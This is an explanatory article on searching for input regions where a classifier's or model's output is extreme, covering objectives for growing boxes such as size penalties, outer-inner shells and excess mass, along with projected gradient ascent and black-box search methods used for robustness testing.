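# Using gradients to search for input regions where a model's output is extreme

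## What it means to search for a region of extreme output

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns numbers, such as a score for each category the image might belong to. Researchers look for inputs that make one of these numbers extreme, meaning very high or very low, mainly to find out where a model fails. They may look for single inputs or for ranges of inputs across which the output stays extreme. If the model is differentiable, they can guide the search with its gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to the input.

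In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) give the simplest case. They rendered a 3D model of a teapot, moved the camera around it in a circle, and recorded the score that Google's image classifier InceptionV3 gave to "teapot". From some angles the score was 100%, but a small turn of the camera took it to almost zero. People in their lab recognised the teapot from every angle. Other classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, behaved similarly.

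InceptionV3 is an old model, and some newer ones do far better. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed rotated objects to people and to models, with two labels to choose from, so guessing would score 50%. People got 98.9% right and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles both text and images, got 97.7%, while the best of five pure vision networks got 70.1%. The test was slightly biased against the vision networks, because another network had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated images. On the rest, the best vision network got 82%. However, *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests of robot-control models in which success rates fell from over 90% to below 30% when the camera viewpoint changed.

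### Points, regions and boxes

Hamdi and Ghanem study a single number, which they call the function of interest:

f(u) = C(R(S, u)), with 0 ≤ f(u) ≤ 1.

S is a fixed three-dimensional shape, here the teapot. The list u holds the scene parameters that vary, R is the renderer that turns the shape and parameters into an image, and C is the classifier's score for the correct category. In the teapot plot, u is just the azimuth, the camera's angle around the object. The two-dimensional experiments add the elevation, the camera's angle above the horizontal. The input space is the set of all allowed values of u, which for these two angles is a rectangle of 360 by 100 degrees.

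The same setup works for any single output and any list of adjustable inputs. For example, u can be the pixel values themselves, as in most work on adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong). Hamdi and Ghanem prefer camera angles because viewpoints change naturally, while finely tuned pixel noise is much less likely to occur on its own.

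A point is one value of u, and a region is a connected set of points. The regions in their method are boxes, which contain every point between a lower bound a and an upper bound b for each input. For one input a box is an interval, and for two it is a rectangle, for example azimuth from 120 to 150 degrees and elevation from 10 to 40. A box in n dimensions takes only 2n numbers to write down and is easy to interpret. But its sides run parallel to the axes, so it fits badly if the model fails along a diagonal strip where the two angles matter in combination. Angles cause another problem because they wrap around, so 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours even though the numbers are far apart.

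### Why one failing input is not enough

A single failing input proves that a failure exists but little more. *Generating provably robust adversarial examples* (Dimitrov, 2022) illustrates this with a handwritten zero. Two attacks find two distorted zeros that a network misclassifies, but the network also misclassifies a whole region of other distortions, which a tester who keeps only the two points would miss.

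It was once unclear whether failing inputs form regions at all. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues guessed that failing inputs are extremely rare and yet close to almost every ordinary input, "much like the rational numbers". Taken literally, this would leave no regions to find, since every interval also contains irrational numbers. It can't be literally true of an ordinary neural network, because the scores are continuous functions of the pixels. If a wrong category has the highest score by some margin, it still does after a small enough change to the input. But the size of these failing neighbourhoods was still not known. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way, and that failing inputs therefore fill contiguous regions.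 If the score for a wrong category rises roughly linearly along some direction, then every input far enough along that direction fails, and so do its neighbours.

Finding regions lets a tester study how often a model fails and under what conditions, which a single failing image would not show. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) put 30 three-dimensional objects, most of them vehicles, into random positions and orientations. For the median object, InceptionV3 classified only 3.09% of the poses correctly. Its confident errors were spread almost evenly over the space of poses, while its correct answers clustered at a few orientations and close to the camera. The researchers then started from poses that the network classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10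 of yaw.

A single extreme point may also be partly due to chance, because a search that keeps the worst of many noisy trials favours unlucky ones. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) test world models, which predict how an environment will change after a given action. They search without gradients for starting conditions that produce large prediction errors, then rerun the top finds with fresh random seeds to see whether the failures repeat. In a separate test, they move one input by one step to see whether the failures persist nearby. They measure risk as the average of the worst two-fifths of the errors. On a simulated pushing task, the neighbourhoods of top finds had an average risk of 1.252, against at most 0.608 around control points. Those failures were regions in a modest sense, since the neighbourhoods were only one step wide.

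Shi and colleagues also warn that, in a region of any size, valid inputs are not necessarily common. A box that covers 5% of the input space contains 5% of real cases only if real inputs are spread evenly over the space. Photos, for example, are not spread evenly, because photographers favour some angles over others.

### Robust and adversarial regions

Hamdi and Ghanem call a box robust if it contains the starting point and meets two conditions, for inputs drawn evenly from the box:

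mean of f ≥ 1 − ε_m, and variance of f ≤ ε_v,

where ε_m and ε_v are small thresholds that the tester picks. The first condition keeps the score high on average. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, should expose boxes where the score is mostly high but sometimes collapses.

Such boxes occur in Hamdi and Ghanem's maps of InceptionV3, which contain patches of very low score, called semantic traps, in the middle of high-scoring areas. If a trap with score 0 takes up 5% of a box and the score is 1 everywhere else, the mean is 0.95 and the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. With ε_m = 0.05 the box passes on its mean, and with ε_v = 0.01 it correctly fails on its variance. But if the trap takes up only 1% of the box, the variance drops to 0.0099 and the box passes both tests. A robust region in this sense can therefore still contain failures. Only a certified region,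 for which a proof covers every input, rules them out.

The variance threshold ε_v also has to be fairly strict to have any effect. A score between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so any box with a mean of at least 0.95 has a variance of at most 0.0475, and a threshold above that excludes nothing.

An adversarial region has a low mean, at most ε_m, and again a variance of at most ε_v. Replacing f by 1 − f turns the search for one into a search for a region with a high mean, so the same algorithm works for both. The mean of 1 − f is 1 minus the mean of f, so it is at least 1 − ε_m exactly when the mean of f is at most ε_m. The variance stays the same, because flipping and shifting a set of numbers does not change their spread. Hamdi and Ghanem state this equivalence, but their printed definition requires the variance of an adversarial region to be at least ε_v. The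 two contradict each other, so the inequality must be a mistake.

With 1,000 categories, the correct one can get a fairly low score and still rank first. Alcorn and colleagues found a typical score of 0.41 among the poses that InceptionV3 classified correctly. A box full of correctly classified poses with scores like this would be neither robust nor adversarial under the thresholds above.

### Gradients, and who can compute them

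The slope of a curve is the rate at which its height changes. If the teapot's score falls by 0.03 for each degree of azimuth, the slope is −0.03. A function of several inputs has one slope for each input, measured with the others held fixed. These slopes are the partial derivatives, and the gradient is the list of them. If the gradient at some camera position is −0.03 per degree of azimuth and 0.01 per degree of elevation, moving the camera 2 degrees around and 1 degree up changes the score by about 2 × (−0.03) + 1 × 0.01 = −0.05. The function f rises fastest in the direction of the gradient and falls fastest in the opposite direction. All of this holds only near the position where the gradient is computed, so the gradient can't be used to detect a trap 20 degrees away.

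The search uses gradients with respect to the model's input and keeps its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, fixed. Training instead uses gradients with respect to the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used input gradients to alter images, and pointed out that backpropagation computes them efficiently. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. For the teapot, it first computes how the score depends on the network's last layer, then on the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. The last step multiplies the score's slope with respect to each pixel by that pixel's slope with respect to each camera angle, then adds up the products for each angle. One backward pass yields every partial derivative.

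The last step needs a differentiable renderer. Standard renderers are not differentiable, because each pixel takes its colour from one surface, and that colour jumps when the surface changes. Hamdi and Ghanem use a renderer by Kato and colleagues that replaces the jump with a linear interpolation, which somewhat reduces image quality.

Someone without backpropagation can still estimate each slope by nudging one input up and down by half a small step h:

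slope for input i ≈ (f with u_i + h/2 − f with u_i − h/2) / h.

Alcorn and colleagues used an ordinary renderer and estimated gradients by finite differences. This takes two evaluations per input, so four for two camera angles and 200,000 for an image with 100,000 pixel values. Exact gradients therefore save little computation when a search varies only a few inputs and a great deal when it varies thousands.

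The available search methods depend on the searcher's access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as one who can at most send queries and read the answers. Region search uses the terms more narrowly: white-box means access to the model's gradients, and black-box means access to its outputs only. Anyone with the model's weights can compute its gradients, while a customer of an online service usually sees only outputs. NIST also distinguishes black-box access to scores from access to final labels alone. With labels alone, f takes only the values 0 and 1, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and its mean over a box is the share of inputs in the box that the model gets right.

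Gradient search also requires inputs that vary smoothly, such as camera angles or pixel values. Text doesn't vary smoothly, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

### Why nobody maps the whole space

When f has only one or two inputs, gradient search is unnecessary, because one can evaluate f on a grid and plot the values. Hamdi and Ghanem did this for azimuth and elevation, sampling every 3 degrees. This took about 4,000 evaluations for each network and shape, or 1.6 million in total for four networks and 100 shapes.

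Grid search becomes impractical as dimensions are added, because a grid with N samples per dimension has N^n points in n dimensions. The teapot plot uses 180 samples per dimension, one every 2 degrees. At that spacing, two dimensions require 32,400 evaluations. Eight require 180^8, or about 1.1 × 10^18, which would take some 35,000 years at a million evaluations per second. A coarser grid, with a sample every 3 degrees, still has about 4 × 10^16 points and can miss a trap narrower than the spacing.

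Random sampling avoids this growth when the goal is only to estimate the overall share of failing inputs. Ten thousand random samples estimate that share to within about one percentage point, whether the space has two dimensions or eight. The 3.09% of Alcorn and colleagues is a figure of this kind, and it doesn't show where the boundaries of a failure lie. To find boundaries, Hamdi and Ghanem start from one input and grow a box around it, evaluating f only at the box's corners (256 in eight dimensions). Their method explores only the surroundings of that input.

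A search for a region then runs in four steps.

1. Define the objective. The tester chooses f and the inputs to vary, and decides how to score a candidate box. The two conditions for a robust region are not enough for this, because a tiny box around any high-scoring point meets them.
2. Find starting points, meaning single inputs where f is already extreme. Random sampling may do, or a search that follows the gradient.
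3. Grow or fit the region. Hamdi and Ghanem push the bounds of a small box outwards. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, go the other way: they collect many failing points, fit a box around them and shrink it.
4. Check the result, either on fresh samples from inside the box or with a proof. The search itself evaluated f at only a few places, and with a corners-only method none of them need lie in the interior.

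## Choosing the objective: a large region or a uniformly extreme one

A tester usually wants a large region where the output is extreme throughout, but these two aims conflict. A tiny box around one high-scoring input is uniformly extreme but too small to be useful, while a box that covers the whole input space includes every input whose output is not extreme. Objectives, the formulas for scoring a box, differ in how much weight they give to size and to uniformity, and they lead to very different boxes even on a simple function.

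A made-up score profile with a single input is enough to show the differences. Let f(u) be the classifier's score for the teapot at camera angle u, measured in degrees from the front. The score is 1 between −20 and 20, falls linearly to 0 at −30 and 30, and stays at 0 beyond. A sensible region could be anywhere from 40 to 60 degrees wide, depending on how much of the slopes the tester accepts.

### Why the plain integral fails

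The obvious objective is the integral of f over the box, which equals the box's width times its mean score. It goes up when the box gets wider and when the scores in it get higher. Its slope is also easy to find. If the upper bound b moves out by a tiny amount h, the box gains a strip of width h and height f(b), so the integral rises by f(b) × h. If the lower bound a moves up by h, the box loses a strip of height f(a). This is the Leibniz rule. Writing I for the integral of f from a to b,

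∂I/∂b = f(b) and ∂I/∂a = −f(a).

The searcher can therefore follow the slope of the objective without knowing any slope of f. Each step needs only the scores at the two ends of the box, which black-box access provides. With a step size η, the update is

b ← b + η f(b) and a ← a − η f(a).

Hamdi and Ghanem prove that this update can send the bounds to infinity when f is positive. Their proof covers only a constant score c, where every step moves each bound outwards by ηc, but the result holds for every positive, continuous f. The upper bound always increases, so if it stayed below some limit, it would converge to a value b* and its steps would shrink to zero. But the steps would approach η f(b*), which is positive, so the upper bound must grow without limit. The same argument applies to the lower bound, which decreases without limit.

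Real classifiers meet this condition. Their scores usually come from a softmax, a formula that turns a network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the score for the correct class never reaches exactly zero. Given enough steps, the box grows until it fills the input space, even where the classifier does badly. This can take a very long time. With the η = 0.1 and 800 steps that Hamdi and Ghanem use, a bound would move only 0.08 degrees at a score of 0.001. In the test profile, the score is exactly 0 outside −30 to 30, so the box stops there.

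Expanding the box into an area where the score is positive, however low, increases the integral. Each remedy below in effect sets a threshold that the score at a bound must exceed before the box grows further.

### A penalty on width

The size-penalised objective subtracts a multiple of the squared width:

P = ∫ f(u) du − (λ/2)(b − a)², with the integral running from a to b.

Its slope at the upper bound is f(b) − λ(b − a), so the box grows there as long as f(b) is above λ times the current width. The lower bound follows the same rule, and the box comes to rest when

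f(a) = f(b) = λ(b − a).

Since f is at most 1, the width cannot exceed 1/λ. This prevents the divergence, but the cap does not depend on f.

With λ = 0.1, the box in the test profile ends up 10 wide, a quarter of the plateau, and its position depends on where the search starts. A search that starts at 0 ends with −5 to 5, and one that starts at 12 ends with 7 to 17. A search that starts above 15 ends with 10 to 20, because the score at the upper bound drops below the score at the lower one and the box moves back onto the plateau. Hamdi and Ghanem saw the same dependence on the start in their experiments and attributed it to local optima. On a flat plateau, the cause is instead that every box of width 10 has P = 10 − 5 = 5, the highest value any box can reach, so a better optimiser would not help.

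The tester could pick a smaller λ, such as 0.025, at which the box covers exactly the plateau, from −20 to 20. But choosing that value requires already knowing that the plateau is 40 wide, which the search was meant to find. Hamdi and Ghanem set λ by trying several values and keeping those that recovered regions they already knew to be robust. They settled on 0.07 to 0.1, which caps the width at between 10 and about 14.

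### Comparing the box with a shell around it

A cap on width would be unnecessary if the objective reflected whether the box had reached the edge of the region. Hamdi and Ghanem took an idea for this from video analysis. In *AutoLoc*, Shou, Gao and colleagues (2018) wanted to find when an action starts and ends in a long video, given a score for that action at each moment. Cutting the video wherever the score crossed a threshold worked poorly, because a high threshold split one action at every brief dip in the score and a low one let in background. So they compared the average score inside an interval with the average just outside it, and looked for intervals where the first was high and the second was low.

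Hamdi and Ghanem's outer-inner objective puts a thin shell around the box. In one dimension the shell runs from A to a and from b to B, where

A = a − α(b − a)/2 and B = b + α(b − a)/2.

They set α to 0.05, so a box 40 wide has a shell 1 wide on each side. The black-box version minimises the integral of f over the shell minus the integral over the box. By the Leibniz rule again, the slope of this difference L at the upper bound is

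∂L/∂b = (1 + α/2) f(B) + (α/2) f(A) − 2 f(b).

This takes four scores per step instead of two, and still no gradient of f.

The upper bound stops moving when the three terms cancel. In a symmetric case, where f(A) = f(B), this happens when f(b) = 0.525 × f(B), so the score just outside the box would have to be almost twice the score at its edge. On a falling slope the score outside is lower, so the box keeps growing until f(b) reaches zero. In the test profile, the box approaches −30 to 30, where the integral is 50 and the mean is 50/60 = 0.83. The plain integral leads to the same box. Hamdi and Ghanem acknowledge this tendency, describing the black-box regions as "surrounded by near 0 values", and give it as a reason for their white-box version, which also uses the slope of f at the bounds.

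If the score never reaches zero, the black-box objective may not prevent divergence. With a constant score c and a box of width w, the integral is αcw over the shell and cw over the box, so L = −(1 − α)cw, which keeps falling as the box grows. At α = 0.05, the shell only slows the growth by 5%.

The shell has so little effect because it is thin and Hamdi and Ghanem compare totals. Shou and colleagues compare averages, which don't depend on the shell's thickness in this way. For a constant score, the averages inside the box and in the shell are equal, so the box doesn't grow without limit. But the gradient is also zero, so a small box in the middle of a plateau would stay where it is. This matters less for Shou and colleagues because their network adjusts candidate intervals of several lengths instead of growing one from a point. Comparing averages also doesn't give a much purer region here.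 With the same thin shell, the best box in the test profile is 59.2 wide and has a mean of 0.84.

### The ratio form

Hamdi and Ghanem derive their objective from a ratio, the integral over the shell divided by the integral over the box, which they want as close to zero as possible. They turn this ratio into a difference with Dinkelbach's method, a 1967 technique for optimising ratios. Chen, Zheng and Xia (2025) describe the general procedure in *Accelerated Dinkelbach Method*.

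1. Take any box and compute its ratio, q.
2. Find the box that minimises the shell's integral minus q times the box's integral.
3. Set q to the ratio of this new box and return to step 2, until the minimum is zero.

The method works because the current box always has a value of zero in step 2. Any box with a negative value has a shell integral smaller than q times its own integral, so its ratio is below q. If no box has a negative value, q is the minimum ratio. Chen and colleagues note that q falls in every round and that convergence is superlinear, meaning the remaining error shrinks by an ever larger factor.

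The black-box objective fixes q at 1 instead of updating it. This weight is correct only if the best achievable ratio is 1, but a thin shell around a box on a plateau gives a ratio of about 0.05.

But full updating would not help in the test profile. Starting from q = 0.05, the smallest box that minimises the difference is again −30 to 30. Its shell contains only zeros, so the ratio is 0 and the procedure ends. Wider boxes minimise the difference equally well, because adding zeros changes neither integral. The 60-wide box therefore results from the ratio itself, not just from the shortcut.

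Small gradient steps might not even reach that box. *Globally Optimal Solutions to a Class of Fractional Optimization Problems* (2023) points out that Dinkelbach's guarantee requires solving each subproblem globally. In the test profile with q = 0.05, the difference is zero whenever a box and its shell both lie on the plateau, so a small box there has zero gradient even though a much better box exists.

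### Subtracting a threshold

A simpler remedy is to subtract a fixed level c from the score before integrating, and to maximise

E = ∫ (f(u) − c) du, with the integral running from a to b.

The slope of the objective with respect to the upper bound b is f(b) − c. The box grows while the score at its edge is above c, shrinks while the score is below c, and stops at the contour f = c. In the test profile with c = 0.9, the contour lies at −21 and 21. The box is 42 wide and the integral of the score over it is 41.9, so the mean score is 41.9/42, or 0.998. Every starting point between −21 and 21 leads to this box.

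The method uses the same two scores per step as the plain integral. The tester has to choose c, as with λ, but c is a score, so its meaning does not depend on the width of the region. It has to suit the model, because the search needs a starting point where f is above c, and a box around a lower-scoring point shrinks to nothing. With c = 0.9, the search would miss most of the poses that InceptionV3 classified correctly in the tests by Alcorn and colleagues, where the typical score was 0.41. For an adversarial region, 1 − f replaces f, so c = 0.9 means a score of at most 0.1.

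Statisticians have studied this objective since the 1980s under the name excess mass. Tsybakov (1997), in *On Nonparametric Estimation of Density Level Sets*, defines it as the integral of f over a set minus c times the set's volume. He credits the approach to Hartigan (1987) and to Müller and Sawitzki (1991). In this work, f is a probability density, and the goal is to find where data points are concentrated. The set with the largest excess mass is the level set, which contains every point where f is at least c.

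*On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves* (2015) gives a short proof that no set has a larger excess mass than the level set, which contains all points where f is at least c. Removing the points where f is below c from any set removes only negative contributions, so the excess mass can't fall. Adding all the missing points where f is at least c adds nothing negative, so again it can't fall. Together, these two changes turn any set into the level set.

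This argument doesn't require f to be a density. *Estimation of regression contour clusters* (Polonik and Wang, 2005) extends the approach to regression functions, which give the expected output for each input. A classifier's score as a function of camera angle is closer to a regression function than to a density.

*Cube root weak convergence of empirical estimators of a density level set* (2020) describes the same level set as both the smallest set that contains a given total of f and the set that contains the largest total for a given volume. In the test profile, no box narrower than 42 has an integral as large as 41.9, and no box of width 42 has a larger one. The level c therefore controls the trade-off between the region's size and the mean of f inside it. Lowering c from 0.9 to 0.5 widens the box from 42 to 50 and lowers the mean from 0.998 to 0.95.

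The guarantee weakens when the search considers only boxes. *On statistical properties of sets fulfilling rolling-type conditions* (2011) notes that the best set in a restricted class equals the level set only if the level set belongs to that class. In one dimension, a single plateau is an interval, so a box fits it exactly. In two dimensions, the average of f along each side of the best box equals c, but parts of a side can be far below c. Suppose f is 1 inside a circle and 0 outside. With c = 0.9, the best box is a square whose sides are about 5% longer than those of the largest square that fits inside the circle. Its four corners, which make up about half a percent of its area, lie outside the circle, where f is 0.

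| Objective | Upper bound stops growing when f(b) falls to | Box from a start at 0 | Mean | Variance | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-penalised, λ = 0.1 | λ times the width | −5 to 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black-box outer-inner, α = 0.05 | about half the score just outside | −30 to 30 | 0.83 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Integral of f − c, c = 0.9 | 0.9 | −21 to 21 | 0.998 | 0.0002 | 0.9 |
| Integral of f − c, c = 0.5 | 0.5 | −25 to 25 | 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.5 |

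### What the mean, the variance and the worst case each hide

Hamdi and Ghanem define a robust region by two conditions, a high mean and a low variance. These objectives don't include those conditions, so a search can return a box that fails them, as the 60-wide box does for any reasonable thresholds. The tester has to check the conditions afterwards, and each is an incomplete test.

A box can have a high mean score even if the score is low in parts of it. In the test profile, the widest box with a mean of at least 0.95 runs from −25 to 25, and the score at its ends is only 0.5. Its variance is 0.014, so a variance threshold of 0.01 rules it out, but the widest box that meets both conditions is still 48.8 wide, with a score of 0.56 at its ends. Variance also can't distinguish a gradual decline from a small region of complete failure, since a box with a perfect score everywhere except for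 complete failure over 1.4% of its width also has a variance of 0.014.

A region with a high mean can still contain inputs where the model fails, as experiments on pixel noise show. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They added random noise of radius 0.03 to images the network had classified correctly, and it was still right 97.64% of the time. For 89.82% of the images, it was right on at least 99% of the noisy versions. If f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the neighbourhoods of those images have a mean of at least 0.99 and a variance of at most 0.0099, so they would count as robust with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.01. But a gradient-based attack, which searched for the worst perturbation, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

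Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the network trained on attacked images. Its mean accuracy under random noise was 99.63%, only two percentage points above the ordinary network's, while its accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 49%. The mean also depends on which inputs the tester considers likely. At a radius of 0.08, for example, the ordinary network was right 76% of the time under uniform noise and 62% under Gaussian noise. A worst-case criterion does not depend on that judgment, as long as the set of allowed inputs stays the same.

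The worst-case score, however, doesn't show how common failures are. A box with one failing input in a million can have the same lowest score as a box in which half the inputs fail. Optimizing the worst case can also make regions much smaller. Suppose the classifier in the test profile fails completely between 5 and 6. The largest box in which every score is at least 0.9 then runs from −21 to 5, and is 26 wide instead of 42. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) similarly object that worst-case training is overly conservative, and aim instead for robustness to most perturbations.

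The threshold objective can give either answer in this example, depending on how the search proceeds. With c = 0.9, each degree of complete failure subtracts 0.9 and each degree of perfect score adds 0.1, so it takes about nine good degrees to offset a bad one. The box from −21 to 21 has an excess mass of 3.1, compared with 2.55 for the box from −21 to 5, so a global search would include the failure. A search that starts at 0 and takes small steps would stop at 5, because the score there falls below c. In one dimension, a box grown in sufficiently small steps from a point above c contains no score below c, so an objective based on averages yields a worst-case property. This no longer holds with more inputs, because a side of the box can cross a region of failure while the average score on that side stays above c.

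Some measures fall between the mean and the worst case. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists several, including the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases. The risk score of Shi and colleagues is one example, averaging the worst two-fifths of the errors. If one box scores 0.99 everywhere and another scores 0 in 1% of it and 1 in the rest, both have a mean of 0.99, but the average over the worst 5% is 0.99 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The tester still has to choose the fraction, and a low-scoring region much smaller than that fraction will still have little effect.

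The right criterion depends on how the inputs arise. Zhao argues that worst-case measures suit security, where an attacker looks for a single bad input, and that the proportion of failures matters more in ordinary use. By that argument, a mean is a reasonable criterion for camera angles that nobody chooses maliciously, if the tester weights the angles by how often they occur.

The search could also optimise the worst case by looking for the largest region that contains only failures. Dimitrov and colleagues describe this as the ideal for adversarial regions, but they don't optimise it directly because small changes to a box can greatly change the result of the proof that every input in it fails, so gradient descent needs very small steps. A poor initial region also tends to lead to a local optimum and a small final region.

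Zhao proposes a version for training that looks for the failing input with the largest ball of failures around it, rather than the input with the largest error. The input with the largest error may sit on a narrow spike, while a less extreme failure lies in the middle of a broad failing area, so the most extreme point is not necessarily the best place to start growing a region. In the implementation that Zhang and colleagues tested, a gradient-based attack runs from several starting points, and the method keeps the failure with the largest neighbourhood in which every input fails. Training took 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 seconds for standard training on attacked images.

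## Finding starting points, with gradients and without

To grow a box, we need a starting point where the model's output is already extreme. If the model has one or two input variables, we can find one with a grid. With dozens, we need a search, and gradients can greatly reduce the computation it takes.

### Projected gradient ascent

The usual gradient method is projected gradient ascent, which moves the input in small steps to increase f and returns it to the allowed set after each step. To find failures, the tester maximizes 1 − f, or the model's error, instead of f.

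1. Rescale every input to run from −1 to 1. Otherwise a single step size would have to suit both an angle in degrees and a distance in metres.
2. Pick a starting input u, for example at random.
3. Compute the gradient of f at u.
4. Step uphill by adding η times the gradient to u, where η is the step size. Many searches use only the signs of the slopes, so that every input moves by exactly η, up or down.
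5. Project u back to the nearest allowed input. If the allowed set is a box, this just means clipping, so an input that has reached 1.1 goes back to 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times and keep the best input seen.
7. Restart from other inputs and keep the best result overall.

With signs and clipping, one round of steps 3 to 5 is

u ← clip(u + η sign(∇f(u)), −1, 1).

A signed step changes the score more than a plain gradient step when the limit is on how far any one input may move. In the earlier teapot example, the score changed by −0.03 per degree of azimuth and by 0.01 per degree of elevation. Suppose neither angle may change by more than 2 degrees per step. To lower the score, a signed step turns the camera by 2 degrees and lowers it by 2 degrees, which reduces the score by about 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. A plain gradient step keeps the slopes' three-to-one ratio, so it turns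 the camera by 2 degrees but lowers it by only 0.67 degrees, which reduces the score by about 0.067. Signed steps also stay the same length where the slope is gentle, but this makes them overshoot a peak, so it helps to shrink η towards the end.

Restarts are necessary because the search climbs the nearest peak, which may not be the highest, and doesn't move where the slope is zero. In the test profile from the previous section, a search for failures that starts at 0 stays there, because the slope is zero between −20 and 20. A search that starts at 25 descends to 30, where the score is 0. If a single run finds a failure with probability p, k independent runs all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.4, ten runs all miss 0.6% of the time.

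An early study of neural-network controllers shows how much the choice of starting point can matter. In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) looked for failures in a simulated steam condenser. The pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second simulation, and the search could vary the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01. They tracked the margin by which the condenser met this requirement, with a negative margin meaning failure. Gradient descent from three constant flows cut the margin from around 0.2 to around 0.0003, but never below zero.

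Random sampling also failed, and so did simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse input to escape a local optimum. Neither found a failure in 50 runs of about 600 simulations each. Yaghoubi and Fainekos then added gradient descent to each method, switching to it whenever the random search had gone 30 or 50 samples without improvement. With each combination, all 50 runs found a failure, after an average of 87 simulations with random sampling and 62 with annealing. The gradients roughly doubled the time per simulation, but these runs took 13 to 16 seconds on average, while the random searches without gradients used up their 60-second limit. The researchers call the method gray-box because it gets gradients from linear approximations that the simulation software supplies, without needing to know the network's architecture.

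### What a gradient costs

Central differences estimate a gradient by nudging each input up and down, which takes two model evaluations per input. With 32 inputs, each gradient takes 64 evaluations, so 30 steps take 1,920.

Backpropagation computes a gradient in a small multiple of the time one evaluation takes. In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) timed simulations of robots, vehicles and power grids with and without it. Computing the gradient as well made a simulation take about 1.1 to 4.7 times as long, and the number of inputs mattered little. In one task, a group of drones has to stay in formation in a wind described by 1,280 numbers. Central differences would take 2,560 simulations per gradient, but backpropagation lengthened a single simulation by only 14% with ten drones and 67% with five. The multiples were highest for a drone that steers by camera, for which the computer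 also had to differentiate the rendered images.

At these rates, central differences take about 14 to 58 times as much computation as backpropagation for 32 inputs. For two inputs, backpropagation may save no computation. It also uses more memory because it has to store intermediate results for the backward pass.

### Searching with outputs only

Black-box searches don't use gradients. The simplest is random sampling, which draws inputs independently and keeps those with the most extreme outputs. Coordinate ascent changes one coordinate of the input at a time and keeps the change if f rises. A common variant visits only the corners of the allowed box, flipping one coordinate at a time from one end of its range to the other.

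Two other methods use the results of earlier samples to choose new ones. Differential evolution maintains a population of inputs. To make a new candidate, it adds a multiple of the difference between two members to a third, then mixes the result with an existing member. The candidate replaces that member if it scores higher. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a normal distribution, then moves the distribution towards the best ones and stretches it along the directions that brought improvement.

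The advantage of a gradient is clearest in an idealised case where each of 32 inputs contributes to the error in proportion to its value, regardless of the others. The worst input is then a corner of the box, and a single gradient is enough to find it, because its signs give the direction to move each input. Coordinate ascent also finds that corner, but needs a sweep of 32 evaluations. Random sampling has almost no chance of getting close. The probability that a random input lies in the right half of all 32 ranges is 1 in 2^32, about one in 4.3 billion.

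### A comparison on 120 models

Real models are more complex than this, so the methods have to be ranked by experiment. In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) ran all of these methods on the same 120 models. The models are neural operators, networks that predict the solutions of physics equations, such as the pressure of a fluid in a heat exchanger. Part of each network runs on a simulated optical processor, a device that computes with light.

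Real processors would differ slightly from their design. A mask might sit a fraction of a pixel off, or light might leak between pixels. Roy and colleagues describe such deviations with 32 parameters, eight in each of four layers, and give each parameter a tolerance range. The ranges form a 32-dimensional box. Each point in the box, combined with one draw of small random fabrication errors, represents a device that meets the specification. The function of interest is the model's average error on 64 fixed test cases, so the search varies the hardware but not the physics problems. The researchers then scored the devices it found on separate cases, to guard against the search exploiting quirks of the original 64.

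The 120 models cover four physics tasks, six training methods and five random seeds. Five of the training methods expose the model to devices from all over the tolerance box, so 100 of the models are box-trained. The other 20 had seen only the random fabrication errors. For each model, the search used 16,256 evaluations:

| Method | Runs | Evaluations per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corners | 1 | 200 | 200 |
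| Coordinate ascent over corners | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Differential evolution | 3 | 3,328 | 9,984 |
| CMA-ES | 4 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Projected gradient ascent | 8 | 31 | 248 |

Each gradient run took 15 signed steps of 0.25 and then 15 of 0.08, clipping to the box after each step. Four of the large steps can move an input from the centre of its range to either end. One run started near the centre of the box, with each parameter shifted by up to 0.05 because some slopes are exactly zero at the centre. Three started at random points. The other four started from the best devices that differential evolution, coordinate ascent, random corners and random sampling had found, so including those searches, they took more computation than the table shows.

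In all 120 models, the search found a device with a larger error than any of 1,000 random devices. Its error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest error among the random devices, with a median of 1.63.

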